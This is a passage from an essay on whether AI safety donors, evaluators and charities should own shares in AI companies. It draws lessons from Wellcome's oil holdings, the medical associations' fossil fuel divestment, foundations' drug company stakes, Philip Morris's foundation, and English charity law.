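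The evaluator would do better to own no shares in the companies it evaluates, or to have them managed by someone who doesn't know what its reports will conclude, than to promise to sell whenever it decides that a company has become too dangerous. If it sells before publishing a damaging report, it avoids a loss by using information that other investors don't have, which could be illegal if the company supplied the information in confidence. If it sells after publishing, it takes the loss, which gives it a reason to soften the report.

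A stake in one company can also lead an evaluator to judge the others too harshly. An evaluator that owns Anthropic shares has a reason to find fault with OpenAI. Tobacco shares rarely created this problem, because health charities opposed all the cigarette makers. The evaluator could avoid favoritism by spreading its money across the leading AI companies, but it would then gain from weaker rules for the whole industry.

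These problems are serious for evaluators and for people who advise governments about particular companies. They matter less for small holdings, such as a few AI shares in an index fund, and for small groups that teach AI safety courses, since nothing such a group says is likely to move a share price. Owning AI shares looks more hypocritical for a group that wants a ban than for one that wants reform, though a large stake is more likely to bias the group that wants reform.

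### How Wellcome engaged with oil companies

Wellcome, the medical research charity, has tried judging companies case by case. In 2015 The Guardian and Medact, a charity that campaigns on health and politics, urged it to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies. Wellcome's director, Jeremy Farrar, refused. In *Fossil fuel divestment is not the way to reduce carbon emissions* (2015), he argued that fossil fuels would remain essential for decades and that some of the companies were much better than others. Wellcome would press each company's board to change, and was prepared to sell if the company did not respond. Farrar thought a charity could make the gesture of selling only once but could meet a board repeatedly, and that the buyers would probably demand less of the companies.

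David McCoy, Medact's director, accepted that a sale would do the companies negligible financial damage. But in *Divestment is no grand gesture* (McCoy, 2015), he replied that they had largely ignored their shareholders. BP, for example, had spent billions of dollars advertising a move beyond petroleum, then closed its solar business and sold its wind business. McCoy also considered it undemocratic to suppose that only shareholders could influence an oil company, and thought a charity as respected as Wellcome should be able to do so without owning shares.

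McCoy's second point applies even better to AI. METR evaluates AI models without taking money from the companies that make them, so a safety group can evidently get those companies' attention without being a shareholder. Anthropic shares carry few formal powers, because the founders can outvote the other shareholders. An early investor may have useful friendships inside the company, but those should last after it sells its shares.

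Abrams, another Medact campaigner, wrote in *Climate crisis* (2022) that Wellcome increased its fossil fuel investments the year after it refused to sell. By 2021, about £1 billion of its £28 billion endowment was in energy companies, including more than £300 million in BP and Shell. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Wellcome would not say what its engagement had achieved. Farrar had said in 2015 that publishing the details would make frank discussions with the boards impossible. That may be true, but without the details, outsiders could not tell whether the policy was working.

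Wellcome's investments apparently helped pay for new oil wells while the charity was pressing oil companies to prepare for a future with less oil. Its American tax filings for 2014 to 2018 listed more than $130 million of a kind of expense that normally comes from drilling new wells, according to *Climate crisis*, a news report by Mahase in the medical journal The BMJ.

In 2022 Wellcome sold its shares in BP and Shell. Wellcome's *Energy investments update* explained that it was moving its money into industries that depend less on the economic cycle, and that the sale was not a criticism of either company's climate policy. Both companies had set net zero targets with Wellcome's encouragement. Robert Hughes, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, told Mahase that the charity had never been able to provide evidence that engagement worked. Wellcome may deserve some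 credit for the targets, but Farrar had written that a single shareholder rarely gets a clear result and that boards respond when many investors ask for the same thing.

Wellcome now publishes figures that make its policy easier to judge. By September 2025, companies with their own net zero targets made up 38 percent of its portfolio by value, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The proportion with a near-term target based on climate science was 24 percent, slightly lower than in 2023. These are modest results after ten years, though the figures also change when Wellcome buys and sells shares.

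A safety donor that wants to influence an AI company as a shareholder should be more open than Wellcome was in 2015, and publish what it is asking for and what would make it sell. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it is holding the shares to reform the company or for the returns. The donor may also find it harder to carry out a threat to sell. BP and Shell made up about 1 percent of Wellcome's endowment, so it could sell them without much trouble. A donor with most of its wealth in Anthropic would lose far more of its future grant money if it sold and the shares then doubled.

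### Why the doctors' associations sold

The BMA voted to give up fossil fuel investments in 2014, and the AMA followed in 2018. Both decisions extended the tobacco precedent to an industry whose products people need. Health Care Without Harm, which campaigns for more sustainable hospitals, praised the AMA and said that the health sector had sold its tobacco shares "as a matter of professional ethics", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Jane Richards, the retired doctor who proposed the BMA's motion, argued that selling would show that the association meant what it said about climate change.

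The AMA's policy covers companies that get most of their income from fossil fuels. The AMA promises to end these investments gradually and only as far as its fiduciary duties allow, according to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *AMA Passes Resolution on Divesting from Fossil Fuels* (2018). The AMA was cautious mostly because its board worried that the wording of an earlier resolution might create a legal risk. The board had accepted that avoiding fossil fuels would have improved the AMA's returns over the previous 20 years, according to the resolution that the American Association of Public Health Physicians submitted.

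Unlike Wellcome's policy, the AMA's rule doesn't depend on how a company behaves. It excludes oil companies with or without a serious climate plan, so it gives them no reason to improve. But it lets the AMA praise or criticize an oil company without having to buy or sell anything. An AI safety group could copy the rule by avoiding companies that get most of their income from developing AI. This would exclude Anthropic and OpenAI but probably not Amazon or Google, which earn most of their money in other ways.

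Wellcome contributes mainly by funding researchers, whereas doctors' associations such as the AMA and the BMA depend more on people listening to them. Large AI safety donors resemble Wellcome, and AI evaluators and advocacy groups resemble the associations. An evaluator therefore has reason to be stricter about owning shares than its donors are, although it can't entirely avoid their conflict of interest.

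The fossil fuel comparison is still imperfect, because many climate campaigners want oil companies to sell far less oil and eventually almost none, which is closer to abolition than anything in the letter to the Senate. The associations' decisions are good evidence that divestment can make sense even when a company's product is useful, but weaker evidence that a group should sell its shares in a company it wants to succeed.

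### Health foundations with shares in drug companies

Drug companies are a closer match for AI companies than tobacco companies are, because health foundations want drug companies to make good drugs and stay in business. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which ran programs to help smokers quit, had about 11 percent of its assets in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products for quitting. Some people had served on the boards of both, according to Stuckler and colleagues. If more smokers used these products to quit, the foundation's work and its investment would both benefit.

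Stuckler and colleagues accept that the two sets of interests may have been aligned. But the foundation also had to choose whether to help smokers by promoting nicotine patches, counseling, or higher cigarette taxes, and Johnson & Johnson would profit most directly from the patches. Johnson & Johnson sold so many other things that promoting patches would have had only a tiny effect on its share price. A similar stake in a company that sold only nicotine patches would have been a much bigger problem. Anthropic is more like that company, because it depends almost entirely on AI.

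The Gates Foundation owned shares in Merck while it was supporting partnerships to test Merck's products. Like Merck's other shareholders, it wanted the products to work, but a test is meant to find out whether they do. There is no evidence that the shares affected any of the foundation's decisions. An AI evaluator that owned shares in the company whose model it was testing would also have a reason to hope for a particular result.

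In 2009 the foundation sold 8.1 million Merck shares, along with large holdings in four other drug companies. It kept an indirect interest in the industry because about half of its stock portfolio was in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, which owned about $2.4 billion of Johnson & Johnson. The foundation owned 3.19 percent of Berkshire, so its share of that holding was worth roughly $77 million. A safety group that sold its Anthropic shares but kept a large holding in Amazon would still have a similar indirect interest in Anthropic.

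Stuckler and colleagues advise foundations to be wary of investing in drug companies that could profit from their grants, even though they consider these companies' products good for health. The Gates Foundation treated tobacco more strictly. It ruled out companies that make their money mainly from activities its founders find "egregious", although it had owned Philip Morris bonds until The New York Times reported on them in 2000. This distinction fits the AI debate fairly well. An organization that thinks building superintelligence is egregious has a reason to avoid AI companies altogether, while one that wants to reform the industry mainly needs to avoid the companies it funds or evaluates.

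### When Philip Morris paid for a smoke-free world

In the late 2010s, Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and planned to give it close to $1 billion. The company presented itself as a reformer that would help smokers move away from cigarettes. Nineteen public health schools, including those at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, said they would not accept the foundation's money.

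Stempel College, a public health school in Florida that joined them, cited Philip Morris's long history of deception and of setting up front organizations. It also objected that the new foundation concentrated on replacing cigarettes with other products instead of preventing people from smoking, and that it had made no commitment to phase out cigarettes.

Less harmful products could still save lives if smokers who can't quit switched to them. The stronger objection is that Philip Morris could pay for research on a smoke-free world without committing to sell fewer cigarettes. An AI company could likewise pay for safety research and still build every system it wanted to. Reformers who own its shares should therefore ask what the company has agreed to stop doing, and under what conditions. Amodei's call for AI firms to slow down is better than saying nothing, but it doesn't commit Anthropic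 to slow down if the others refuse.

Anthropic might argue that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Philip Morris could have made a similar argument, but smokers gain nothing from buying an equally deadly cigarette from a more responsible company. With AI, it may matter a great deal who builds the most powerful systems. This difference is the best reason to take an AI company's reforms more seriously than a tobacco company's. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, so people without shares should assess it.

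### Two AI charities under English law

The balancing test in English charity law can produce different results for charities with the same investments. Suppose two charities work to protect the public from dangerous AI, and each has an endowment of £20 million, including £1 million of shares in a leading AI company. Their advisers expect the shares to return 10 percent a year and a replacement investment to return 6 percent, so selling would cost each charity £40,000 a year.

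The first charity campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. An English charity can't exist only to change the law, so the ban has to be a way of achieving some other purpose. This makes the conflict slightly less obvious than a cancer charity's, but the trustees can reasonably conclude that a company trying to build superintelligence endangers the people they are supposed to protect. They don't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. The conflict is serious and selling would cost only 0.2 percent of the endowment, so they should sell. They might keep one share so they can question the board, as the anti-smoking charity ASH does with BAT.

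The second charity wants the company to improve, and spends £2 million a year testing AI models. Its trustees may think the company's success would make the public safer, in which case the business doesn't conflict with the charity's purpose. A trustee's distaste for AI profits is not by itself a good reason to give up £40,000 a year.

But officials may not believe the charity's tests if it owns part of the company. If the shares made its work even 2 percent less effective, the charity would waste £40,000 a year, as much as it would lose by selling. The trustees can treat this as harm to the charity's purpose even if no donor complains, and they should probably sell. If the charity taught courses instead of testing models, it could more reasonably keep the shares.

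A large gift could make the difference between the two charities much less important. Suppose a donor gives the second charity another £60 million of the same company's shares. The charity would then have £61 million of its £80 million in one company, and would lose £30.5 million if the share price halved. Trustees have to consider diversification whatever they think of AI, so they should plan to sell most of the shares as soon as they are free to. To justify keeping them for influence, they would need evidence that the company listens to its shareholders and would stop listening to the charity if the charity sold.
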